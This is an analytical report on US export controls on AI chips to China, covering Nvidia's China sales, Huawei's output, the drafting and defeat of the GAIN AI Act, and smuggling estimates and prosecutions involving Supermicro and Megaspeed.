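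Licensed H200s cannot make up most of the 34 per cent. At $27,000 each, 678,000 H200s would have brought in about $18 billion, and Nvidia reported far less than that from China. The first large H200 deliveries to the mainland came after June. IDC did not name the Nvidia models it counted or say whether it included smuggled chips. Some of the chips may be H20s that Nvidia sold earlier and that dealers or server makers still held. Others may be cheaper graphics cards that customers put in servers.

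IDC also counts chips rather than spending or computing power, so a cheap card for running chatbots counts as much as the most powerful training chip. A company can have a third of shipments but a much smaller share of spending.

Huang seems to mean the powerful data-centre chips that Nvidia can sell directly to Chinese customers. By that definition, "practically zero" was about right in late 2025 and the first half of 2026, and has been again since 17 November. It was wrong for the quarter to October. Huang has valued the Chinese market at $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter, and Nvidia's $2.4 billion would be about 19 per cent of that.

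Nvidia and IDC may also assign the same chip to different places. If a Chinese company bought an H200 and kept it in Hong Kong, Nvidia might record revenue from China while IDC recorded no shipment to the mainland.

### How many chips Chinese companies make

IDC's figures are also a rough guide to Chinese supply in 2026, though they measure shipments, which can include chips made earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in six months, up from more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025. Nine of the eleven Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracked increased their shipments.

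The 2025 figure seems to conflict with Kessler's June 2025 forecast that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei had probably built up a stock of dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies for Huawei through shell companies. Huawei could put these into finished chips regardless of how much Chinese factories produced. IDC may also have counted smaller Huawei chips that Kessler left out.

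Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend range. A 910C contains two dies. If Huawei keeps up its pace from the first half of 2026, it will ship about 1.14 million chips that year. If most of them are 910Cs, they will need more than 1.6 million dies, so Huawei must be selling many single-die chips, using up old stock or making more dies than it planned.

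Computing power is a better measure than the number of chips. A 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, so 600,000 of them would total about 7.2 billion, less than the 9.5 billion of the H200s in Hong Kong. McGuire estimated in December 2025, on assumptions generous to Huawei, that Huawei would produce about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If that is right, a single large shipment of H200s could add more computing power than a year's output of Huawei's best chips.

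The H20's TPP is only about a fifth of the 910C's, and its main advantages are fast memory and Nvidia's software. Selling H20s therefore adds less to China's computing power than selling the same number of H200s, so the case for selling them is stronger.

### How the two arguments fared

Huang's claim that China would get chips anyway was partly right. Nvidia's shipments to China fell by about 530,000 chips in a year, or 44 per cent, but other suppliers' shipments rose by more, and the total grew by about 5 per cent. However, shipments of graphics processors, the type that companies most often use for training, fell by 26 per cent, while shipments of other AI chips rose by nearly 80 per cent. Chinese companies found enough chips to run models, but not enough of the ones they wanted for training.

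Prices suggest a severe shortage. CNA reported that by the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China wanted more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. That is more than $110,000 a chip, about four times the price Reuters reported for Nvidia's own sales, though the server price includes other parts. Buyers would not pay this if Huawei could supply a good substitute. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, with a total list price of more than $35 billion. Nvidia told partners that they might get only 5 to 10 per cent of what they had asked for, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*.

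Opponents of H200 sales therefore have good evidence that each chip would add to China's computing power, at least for now. The same orders support Huang's argument, because they suggest that large Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia when given the choice, even for running models, which Chinese chips do reasonably well.

The claim that sales to China pay for the next generation of chips looks weak for Nvidia in 2026. In the quarter when it earned $2.4 billion from Hopper sales to China, Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion and gave shareholders $28.1 billion in dividends and share purchases. It has plenty of money for research and more demand elsewhere than it can meet. The investment bank Jefferies thought the remote-access rule might cost Nvidia at least $44 billion next year, but Kress told analysts that the rule would not affect total revenue because of the backlog of orders for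 Nvidia's newest chips, The Vanguard USA reported. TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell chips with the same 4-nanometre process, so making an H200 for China may use factory capacity needed for another customer's chip. The claim would be stronger if demand elsewhere fell, and it is already stronger for the equipment makers.

Beijing's behaviour is the best evidence for the claim that American chips create dependence. Chinese officials held back 600,000 chips that Chinese companies badly wanted, apparently because they feared relying on American technology. They may also have wanted to protect Huawei's sales or gain leverage in trade talks. But their refusal also shows the weak point in Huang's plan, which is that the United States can't make China accept chips offered on terms meant to keep it dependent.

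It is much harder to say how much of Nvidia's decline each government caused. US restrictions alone blocked the H20 for only about three months in 2025. After that, US conditions and Chinese restrictions applied at the same time, so either could explain Huawei's gains in 2026. Huang blames US controls, but in the first half of 2026 Washington was licensing H200s and Beijing was refusing most of them. His supporters can reply that Beijing turned against Nvidia because Washington had repeatedly cut off supply since 2022. This is plausible, but Beijing had been trying to replace foreign chips since at least 2015, when it set targets for making its own.

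The years before April 2025 are more useful for judging dependence, because for most of that period Nvidia could sell weaker chips to China without a licence, and Beijing mostly let companies buy them. Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, rose from $5.8 billion in 2022 to $17.1 billion in 2024, according to Asianet Newsable. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model in late 2024 on 2,048 H800s, the chips with slower links that Nvidia had made for China. Its engineers stayed on Nvidia's software, as Huang would have predicted, but they used it to build a model that came close to the best American ones of the time.

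## The GAIN AI Act

In September 2025, while Nvidia was trying to revive its H20 sales to China, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, submitted the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would have required exporters to offer advanced chips to American customers, and certify that no American customer was still waiting, before selling the chips to China or another arms-embargoed country. The Senate passed the measure in October, but negotiators left it out of the final defence bill in December after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

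### Which chips and which countries

The Congressional Record (2025) contains the text that Banks and Warren submitted on 2 September. It covered any chip that met at least one of these tests:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2
- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second, links to other chips of at least 1,100, or at least 1,700 for the two together

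The first two tests repeat the lower limits of BIS's second tier. The third covers the H20, which falls just under the other two but has a memory bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes a second. BIS's rules exempt chips that aren't meant for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800. The amendment had no such exception, so it also covered gaming cards such as the RTX 4080, which has a TPP of about 3,100.

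Exporters would have needed a licence to send these chips anywhere except to three groups of mostly friendly countries. The certifications about American buyers applied only to exports to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo and to any "country of concern". The amendment defined "country of concern" unusually, as a country that the Director of National Intelligence judged to be hosting, or intending to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country. Djibouti, which has a Chinese naval base, would be an obvious candidate.

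Versions of the bill differ on whether they bar any chips outright. Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) reported that the Senate measure would prohibit exports of any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to any country. In the Banks and Warren amendment, that threshold appears only in a "sense of Congress", a non-binding statement of opinion, which called for a policy of denying licences for the most powerful chips. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, used the same statement in his House version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). Banks and Warren dropped it from a separate bill they introduced later in the autumn.

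### What an exporter had to certify

For a sale to an embargoed country or a country of concern, the exporter had to certify that:

- it had published its intention to sell, with the price and quantity, given Americans at least 15 business days to ask for the chips on the same terms, and preferred those who did
- it had no backlog of American requests for the chip or a comparable one
- it could not foresee the sale causing such a backlog, or reducing the production capacity available to Americans
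- it was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones

BIS had to refuse a licence if any of this was missing. According to Mondaq, the version that the Senate passed also required that foreign buyers not use the chips to compete with American companies outside the buyers' home markets. Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) described the same condition. Read strictly, it would have ruled out, even if chips were plentiful, many of the biggest Chinese customers, such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Alibaba, which rents out computing power in several Asian countries.

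### How a rule of priority becomes a ban

Suppose a Chinese company whose business is entirely domestic orders 1,000 H20s, while an American start-up is waiting for 100 chips.

Nvidia publishes the offer and waits three weeks. The start-up can ask for 100 H20s at the price the Chinese company agreed to pay, even if that price included a bulk discount. Nvidia has to fill the start-up's order first. If it has 1,000 chips in stock, it could then sell the other 900 to the Chinese company, which would lose a tenth of its order.

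The start-up more likely wants H200s, because few Americans want a chip weakened to comply with export rules. Nvidia then has to decide whether it can certify that there is no backlog for a "comparable" chip. The amendment did not define "comparable" and left BIS to decide how to measure a backlog. If BIS counted the H200 as comparable and Nvidia had none ready, Nvidia could not certify this, and BIS would have to refuse the whole order of 1,000 chips, whether the start-up was waiting for 100 chips or one.

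Nvidia would also have to certify that a sale would take no production capacity from Americans. It could fairly do so for H20s already in a warehouse, but this is harder for newly made H20s, which compete with American orders for TSMC's factory capacity.

Nvidia could remove the obstacle by delivering the start-up's 100 chips. When chips are plentiful, the rule therefore delays the Chinese company's order by a few weeks. When they are scarce, another American order is always waiting. If Nvidia could make 100,000 comparable chips a month and Americans ordered 90,000, it would have 10,000 left to export. If Americans ordered 110,000, the queue would grow by 10,000 every month, and Nvidia could never certify that it was empty. Sales to China would fall to zero, although American demand exceeded supply by only 10 per cent. Without the rule, a seller would probably make all its customers wait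 a little longer.

The wording could have produced a ban even without a shortage. Chipmakers build many products to order. If Americans order 90,000 chips a month and each order takes four months to fill, then

$$90{,}000 \times 4 = 360{,}000$$

chips are on order at any moment, even when every delivery arrives on time. Neuffer (2025), writing to congressional leaders for the Semiconductor Industry Association, warned that officials might count this normal production time as a backlog. He concluded that certification would be "virtually impossible" and that BIS would end up denying licences for a wide range of commercial chips.

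The sponsors accepted part of this. Taipei Times (2025) reported that Banks said the measure would curb exports to China and other adversaries. The amendment's statement of policy called for restricting weaker chips for as long as American buyers were waiting for "those same chips", in effect a ban that lasts as long as the shortage. Other supporters denied that it was a ban. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, complained that the bill did not stop sales to China and only ensured that American companies got their chips first.

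Which description is accurate depends on supply. By November 2026, Nvidia had a long backlog of orders for its newest chips. If the GAIN AI Act had been in force and BIS had treated those chips as comparable to the H200, Nvidia could hardly have made its H200 sales that autumn.

### Was anyone waiting?

Nvidia responded to the bill on 4 September 2025, when a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the company's foreign sales "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything" and that pundits were feeding Congress "fake news" about chip supply. Nvidia had also denied that H20 sales reduced its supply of other chips.

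That denial was plausible for the H20s Nvidia already had, since it had written off much of its stock when Washington stopped the sales in April. It was less convincing for future products. MacKenzie, in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, pointed out that Nvidia was developing the B30A, a chip for China based on the newer Blackwell design and more powerful than the H100. MacKenzie was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that campaigned for the bill. Making large numbers of B30As would have used capacity that could have gone to Blackwell chips for American customers.

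Brad Carson, the group's president, said that because supply was constrained, every advanced chip sold abroad was one the United States could not use. This overstates the case, since a finished H20 that no American wants is an exception, but it is nearly true of any new chip when TSMC's factories are full.

The main case that no shortage existed came from *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, a commentary by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. It relied on Nvidia's assurance that it never deprived American customers, and on a July 2025 remark by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. Nvidia's assurance comes from the company that the bill would restrict, and later events undercut Kratsios's claim. In Nvidia's November 2025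 results announcement, Huang said that cloud GPUs were sold out, and demand still exceeded supply a year later. Huang was describing chips for rent, which can run out while Nvidia still has some to sell, but companies that have rented out every chip they own usually want to buy more.

Nvidia's position also has an internal problem. If no American customer was waiting, Nvidia could have certified that, and the bill would have required little of it beyond paperwork. If certification really was impossible, either American customers were waiting or Banks and Warren had drafted the bill badly. Neuffer blamed the drafting, and much of his criticism was right.

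### The industry's other objections

Nvidia also called the bill a revival of the diffusion rule, which its spokesperson described as "based on doomer science fiction". Both measures required licences for most of the world, and Neuffer counted more than 140 countries that would newly face restrictions. But the amendment had no national caps or control on model weights, and the diffusion rule gave American buyers no right of first refusal. Howell wrote that the diffusion rule made chip companies keep half their output for domestic users. In fact, it required approved data-centre operators, such as Microsoft, to keep half their computing power in the United States, and chip companies could sell abroad within the caps.

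Howell's charge of protectionism is stronger. He argued that Washington had created the controls to keep the most advanced technology from China, and that the bill would instead give American buyers priority for weaker chips. The certifications depended almost entirely on the American market. An exporter did not have to show that a Chinese buyer had no military ties, though BIS could still consider that when reviewing the licence. In a year with spare chips, the bill would have done nothing new to stop a weapons laboratory from buying them.

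Supporters could reply that giving American buyers priority also serves national security when computing power is short, because a chip that goes to an American company instead of a Chinese one widens the gap between the two countries. Carson made this case, citing both economic competitiveness and national security. The argument holds only during a shortage, so holding back China's AI development permanently would require a limit that applies even when American buyers aren't waiting for chips.

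Howell also argued that extra licensing would slow deliveries to everyone and give Huawei an opening. He quoted David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, who called excessive delays "a gift for Huawei". The three-week notice would have been a small delay for a product that takes months to make. Applying for licences to sell in 140 more countries would have been a much bigger burden, especially for ordinary commercial products.

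### The second draft

Later in 2025 Banks and Warren introduced the GAIN AI Act as a separate bill, with Tom Cotton, Chuck Schumer, Dave McCormick and Chris Coons as co-sponsors. Comparing the Senate Banking Committee's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) with the September amendment shows how much they changed on points that Neuffer had raised:

| Neuffer's complaint | September amendment | Later Senate bill |
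|---|---|---|
| Any American could block a sale by signalling interest | A request was enough | The buyer must take material steps to complete the purchase within 15 business days of the request |
| Normal production time might count as a backlog | No definition of backlog | Only a documented order that the seller can't fill within standard lead times |
| Exporters would have to publish confidential information | Notice must give price and quantity | No duty to disclose customers, terms, schedules or prices |
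| Chips for gaming would need licences | No exception | Data-centre chips only |
| More than 140 new countries | Licence needed outside the exempt groups | Licence needed only for companies in, or with headquarters or a parent in, a country of concern |
| Outdated thresholds fixed in law | No power to change them | BIS may add new ones after three years |

The sponsors also required exporters to look only 12 months ahead and to consider only information they already had. They replaced the intelligence assessment of military bases with BIS's existing country lists, plus Hong Kong and Macau. A critical Brookings commentary, *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*, put the total at about two dozen countries.

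In the example of the 1,000 H20s, the start-up could now block the sale only if it had placed a proper order and Nvidia was late in filling it. The 360,000 chips on routine order would no longer block it. But one late order for a comparable American chip would still stop the entire sale to China, so the bill could act as a ban during a shortage.

A House draft of 30 October would have avoided this by requiring exporters to certify only that they had given Americans a right of first refusal (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025). Nvidia would have sold the start-up any H20s it wanted and sent the rest to China. This version best fits the sponsors' promise to put Americans first in line, and Nvidia's complaint that the bill harmed sales abroad would have been much weaker against it.

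### Why Microsoft and Amazon supported it

Microsoft and Amazon backed the bill, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. Both are among Nvidia's largest customers, and the bill would have given them priority over Chinese rivals in buying chips. Anthropic, which trains its models on rented chips, also supported it.

The cloud companies had a second interest in the later Senate bill. It would have created a category of "trusted United States persons", who could put chips in their own data centres in most countries without the licences that BIS required. A company would qualify if it met security standards, kept most of its computing power in the United States, passed annual audits, and was no more than 10 per cent owned by entities from countries of concern. The commentary in War on the Rocks called this the bill's most significant provision. It would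 have let qualifying companies expand abroad without the caps that Microsoft had opposed in the diffusion rule, on security terms that Microsoft had already said it could accept.

Their support is therefore mixed evidence of a shortage. Big buyers know better than anyone outside Nvidia how long they wait for chips, and a promise of priority would be of little use to them if their orders already arrived on time. But the exemption alone could have won their support. Microsoft and Amazon also compete with Alibaba, which rents out computing power outside China, so they would have benefited from anything that left Alibaba short of chips.

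### From the Senate vote to the final bill

Roger Wicker, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, included the GAIN AI Act in his package of changes to the defence bill. By late September Sacks was urging Senate Republicans to remove it, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Administration officials feared it would undercut their plan to sell American technology worldwide and conflict with their recent deals on chip sales to China.

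The Senate kept the GAIN AI Act in its defence bill, which passed on 9 October by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). That vote is a poor measure of support for the Act. The roll calls in LegiScan's *US SB2296* (2025) include separate votes on several other amendments that day, but none on this one. Few senators would oppose an entire defence bill because of one section on chip exports.

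In the House, Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, never got a floor vote on their version. The House passed its own defence bill on 10 September by 231 votes to 196, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, without any such provision. So when negotiators merged the House and Senate bills, supporters had to persuade House leaders to accept a provision that the House had never voted on and that a Republican White House opposed.

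Huang came to Washington on 3 December, as the negotiations were ending. He told reporters outside the office of the House speaker, Mike Johnson, that he was there to "answer questions about AI". During a visit to the Capitol around then, he also told reporters that the GAIN AI Act would harm the United States. Within days, news emerged that negotiators had left the act out.

Transport Topics, which carried Bloomberg's account, treated the result as a lobbying victory for Nvidia. The company lobbied hard, but the White House's opposition and the gap in the House bill might have produced the same result on their own. Trump was also about to allow H200 sales to China, and a law requiring proof that no American customer was waiting would have made those sales much harder.

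Part of the idea survived in BIS's January 2026 rule on the H200, which requires exporters to certify that a sale won't delay any American order. The rule does not require them to offer the chips to Americans first, and BIS can change it at any time, which it could not have done with an act of Congress.

### Nvidia's lobbying and the exchange of December 2026

Banks raised the defeat with Huang a year later, on 3 December 2026, at a televised Senate Banking Committee hearing on Nvidia's compliance with export controls. Huang had just said that the most powerful chips should go to American companies. According to Eastland, Banks replied that Nvidia "spent $5 million dollars, hired dozens of lobbyists" to fight his bill, and asked whether Huang now supported it. Banks reminded Huang that he had called the bill detrimental. Huang said that he did not recall the comment and did not know the details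 of the bill.

The $5 million figure comes from Banks, and spending on a single bill is hard to check. Companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter and list the issues they raised, but they don't have to say how much they spent on each bill. Nvidia was also lobbying on H20 licences and proposals to track its chips during the same period, so its filings could confirm that it spent $5 million in a year and employed dozens of lobbyists, but not that all of them worked against the GAIN AI Act.

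Even if the whole $5 million went to this fight, it was small compared with the money at stake. Nvidia's revenue averaged about $53 million an hour in the quarter to October 2026, so that amount is less than six minutes of sales. In the spring of 2025, the H20 ban stopped Nvidia from shipping $2.5 billion of chips in a single quarter.

Huang could have defended himself better by arguing that wanting Americans to get the best chips first is consistent with opposing a law that blocks a sale to China when a US delivery is late. He could also have pointed out that the chips Nvidia most wanted to sell to China in 2025 were not its best. His claim not to know the details is harder to accept, because the bill was Nvidia's main fight in Congress that year and he had criticised it to reporters himself.

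## Chip smuggling, Supermicro and Megaspeed

The hearing where Banks asked Huang about the GAIN AI Act was mostly about smuggling. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," Huang told the senators, according to the L.A. Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026). In 2025 he had said publicly at least twice that Nvidia knew of no diversion. Much of the case for tracking chips depends on how many reach China illegally and on what the sellers knew.

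Smuggling often begins with a legal sale. A company outside China buys servers, declares that it will use them itself, and passes them on through brokers. Estimates of smuggling exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries and use remotely, because this was usually legal until BIS's rule of November 2026.

### How many chips

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, at first guessed that hundreds of controlled AI chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China in 2023 (CNAS 2023). That guess soon looked out of date. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Allen said industry sources had told him that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024. He also cited reporters at The Information, who interviewed people in eight smuggling networks that year and got evidence from each network of deals worth more than $100 million.

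CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The researchers simulated two smuggling routes many times, varying their guesses for each unknown. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers, and in the other, working cloud companies buy in bulk and send part of their purchases to China. The researchers also found 132 advertisements for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but they called that data patchy and probably unreliable.

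In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in the three months after Washington stopped sales of the H20. According to Reuters' *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* (2025), the newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge. The figure is a minimum for a short period when the ban had pushed up demand, so quadrupling it would not give a reliable annual estimate.

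The most detailed estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power. It measures chips in H100 equivalents, with a B200 counted as about two and a half H100s, and combines two methods.

The first method starts with chips that leave the legal supply chain. Epoch added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It then made a deduction for allegations that might be wrong and for chips that might never have reached China. Finally, it scaled the result up for smuggling that nobody had detected, on a median guess that a quarter comes to light. The median result was 530,000. Working backwards, Epoch must have treated roughly 130,000 as solid, so the total depends heavily on the share detected:

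| Share of smuggling detected | Total, if 130,000 H100 equivalents are solid |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 80% | about 160,000 |

Epoch considered this whole range of detection rates plausible. It based the 25 per cent figure partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Smugglers may be harder to catch than tax evaders, whose records the authorities already hold. But, as Epoch points out, one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments.

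The second method starts with the Chinese black market and multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The result depends mostly on the number of chips per seller, because that range is so wide. This method gave a median of 700,000.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
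| CNAS, first estimate | 2023 | Hundreds of chips | Up to low thousands |
| CNAS, second estimate | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Financial Times | Three months of 2025 | At least $1 billion | None given |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, both methods combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

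The last two rows agree fairly well, but this is weaker support than it looks because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk's analyst built on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch took much of its second method from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. Epoch's first method has a different weakness, which is that Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90 per cent of the computing power in its list of allegations.

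Epoch AI has since reported on its *Geopolitics of AI* page that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap. Sellers have to deceive Malaysian officials but have little to hide from Chinese ones, because China doesn't prohibit the sale of these chips. However, customs offices also classify and value goods differently, which may account for some of the $3.2 billion difference.

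The combined evidence makes it very likely that smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of H100 equivalents, but it doesn't show whether the total is closer to 300,000 or a million. By Epoch's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. The smuggled total in that estimate is also slightly more than the 600,000 H200s that later piled up in Hong Kong, since an H200 has the same TPP as an H100.

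Supporters of tighter controls see these figures as evidence that smuggling undoes much of what the controls achieve. Chipmakers can answer that legal sales take business from smugglers, and Epoch noted that black-market demand seemed to fall when Washington first allowed H20 sales again.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send American servers to China without a licence. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president of the server maker Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The indictment does not name Supermicro, but the company has acknowledged ties to all three, which it says it has cut.

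According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, claiming to be the final user. Prosecutors allege that a large share went on to China, including at least $510 million between late April and mid-May 2025. The defendants allegedly showed Supermicro's auditors thousands of non-working replicas and used some of the same replicas to prepare for a Commerce Department inspection.

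Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The court has made no finding against Liaw, who denies the charges, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Patel (2026) wrote in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that Liaw's trial had moved from November to March 2027. Chang has not appeared in court.

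The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the Southeast Asian company bought. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China, but the only amount they specify is $510 million. Epoch therefore assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion was diverted. The Financial Times figure may include some of the same servers, since the two periods overlap and the newspaper's sources often mentioned Supermicro machines.

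Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, and they say the defendants deceived its compliance staff. UA.News' *In the US, Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reported that an independent review in August found that the company's current senior management did not know of the scheme. That finding does not cover Liaw, who belonged to senior management until he left. If the charges are true, he knew of the scheme and the company's auditors did not. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia of anything in the case.

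Within two weeks, prosecutors announced another case, alleging that two Americans and a Chinese national had tried to buy millions of dollars of chips from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand (the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*). Nvidia told the trade magazine CRN that this showed "our due diligence process works well", because the defendants had got no chips from Nvidia (CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). That is a fair point about this case, but it is weak evidence about the buyers that passed the checks. The servers in the Supermicro case contained Nvidia chips.

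### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore, founded in 2023. Bloomberg reported that by November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia's own inspections had found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites, which leaves

$$136{,}000 - 86{,}000 = 50{,}000$$

chips unaccounted for. They need not be in China. Huang testified that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them, and some may have been in transit or at sites that Nvidia didn't visit. Epoch allowed for the possibility that none had been diverted.

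Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. No one has charged it with a crime. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal one. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), summarising a joint statement by the two departments, reports that Commerce asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list the next month.

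At the hearing, Huang gave a reason for that decision. Nvidia had sent people to check Megaspeed's equipment, including at a site in Malaysia, and they could not open some of the boxes. He said Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, then stopped the sales.

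Huang also testified that chips leaked to China through "our customers' customers' customer". Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reported that he said Nvidia makes its direct customers obey the controls but sees little of what happens further down the chain. This explanation fits the Supermicro case well but the Megaspeed case less well, because press reports indicate that Nvidia supplied some of Megaspeed's hardware directly. Nvidia could also inspect Megaspeed's equipment and cut the company off.

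On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six related firms to its Entity List, the US trade blacklist. Anyone who wants to send them goods covered by US export rules now needs a licence, and applications face a presumption of denial. Chris McGuire, the former White House official who opposes chip sales to China, argued that the listing would have essentially no effect, because TSMC makes most Nvidia chips in Taiwan and BIS had left out a designation that extends the listing to more foreign-made goods. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, in Tom's Hardware, disputes this on the grounds that a separate rule already covers the most advanced chips wherever they are made, so the gap probably concerns weaker ones.

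### What Nvidia said at the time

| Date | What was happening | What Huang or Nvidia said publicly |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its Megaspeed records; the alleged $510 million of Supermicro shipments end in mid-May | Huang says there is no evidence of any diversion of AI chips |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed | The list is internal |
| July 2025 | The Financial Times reports $1 billion of smuggling | Nvidia says that building data centres from smuggled chips is a losing proposition |
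| November 2025 | The Megaspeed investigation continues | Huang tells Bloomberg that Nvidia has found "no diversion" |
| March 2026 | Prosecutors announce both server cases | Nvidia says its checks work well |
| December 2026 | House and Senate committees question Huang | Huang says computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled |

Senator Warren read the Bloomberg remark back to Huang and accused him of lying to the public and to investors. According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, Huang replied that his statements were truthful and that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. He still says Nvidia has found no proof against Megaspeed.

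Even if that defence is right, Huang's claim of "no diversion" in November 2025 went further than Nvidia's own checks could support. Five months earlier, Nvidia had stopped selling to a very large customer that would not let it finish an inspection, so the inspection could not show that nothing was missing. "We have found no proof" would have been accurate. It is unclear whether Huang knew this when he spoke. He testified that he had learned of the government's investigation "sometime in 2024" but heard about the sales ban only later, and he could not remember when.

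His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), makes the narrower claim that, as far as he believed, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was passing them to China or was going to. This could be true even if many customers were diverting chips, as long as Nvidia had not concluded that they were. The claim is therefore only as reassuring as Nvidia's efforts to detect diversion were thorough.

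The best evidence on that point comes from Teter, who spoke to House members behind closed doors on 2 December, a day after Huang. The only public accounts come from the lawmakers, who have their own political interests. Huang had reportedly told them that Teter was really in charge of compliance. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Teter had told them that no one was really in charge of it, and that Teter knew of no checks by Nvidia on H200s after they had shipped to China (Engadget's *US lawmakers say NVIDIA lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang's testimony*).

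The Republicans in the room disagreed about Teter. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, called him "beyond forthright", according to CBS News' *Nvidia lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang in interview, GOP chairman says*. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said Teter could not give straight answers about compliance, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers say Nvidia’s top lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang*. Moolenaar also said that Megaspeed had been on the no-sell list "for years", but it had been there for about 17 months, according to the government's dates.

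Nvidia said Teter had answered specific questions about its compliance programme. The company has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, set up a board committee on export controls, and released software meant to detect smuggled chips. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas, but KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said investigators do not view the company as a target.

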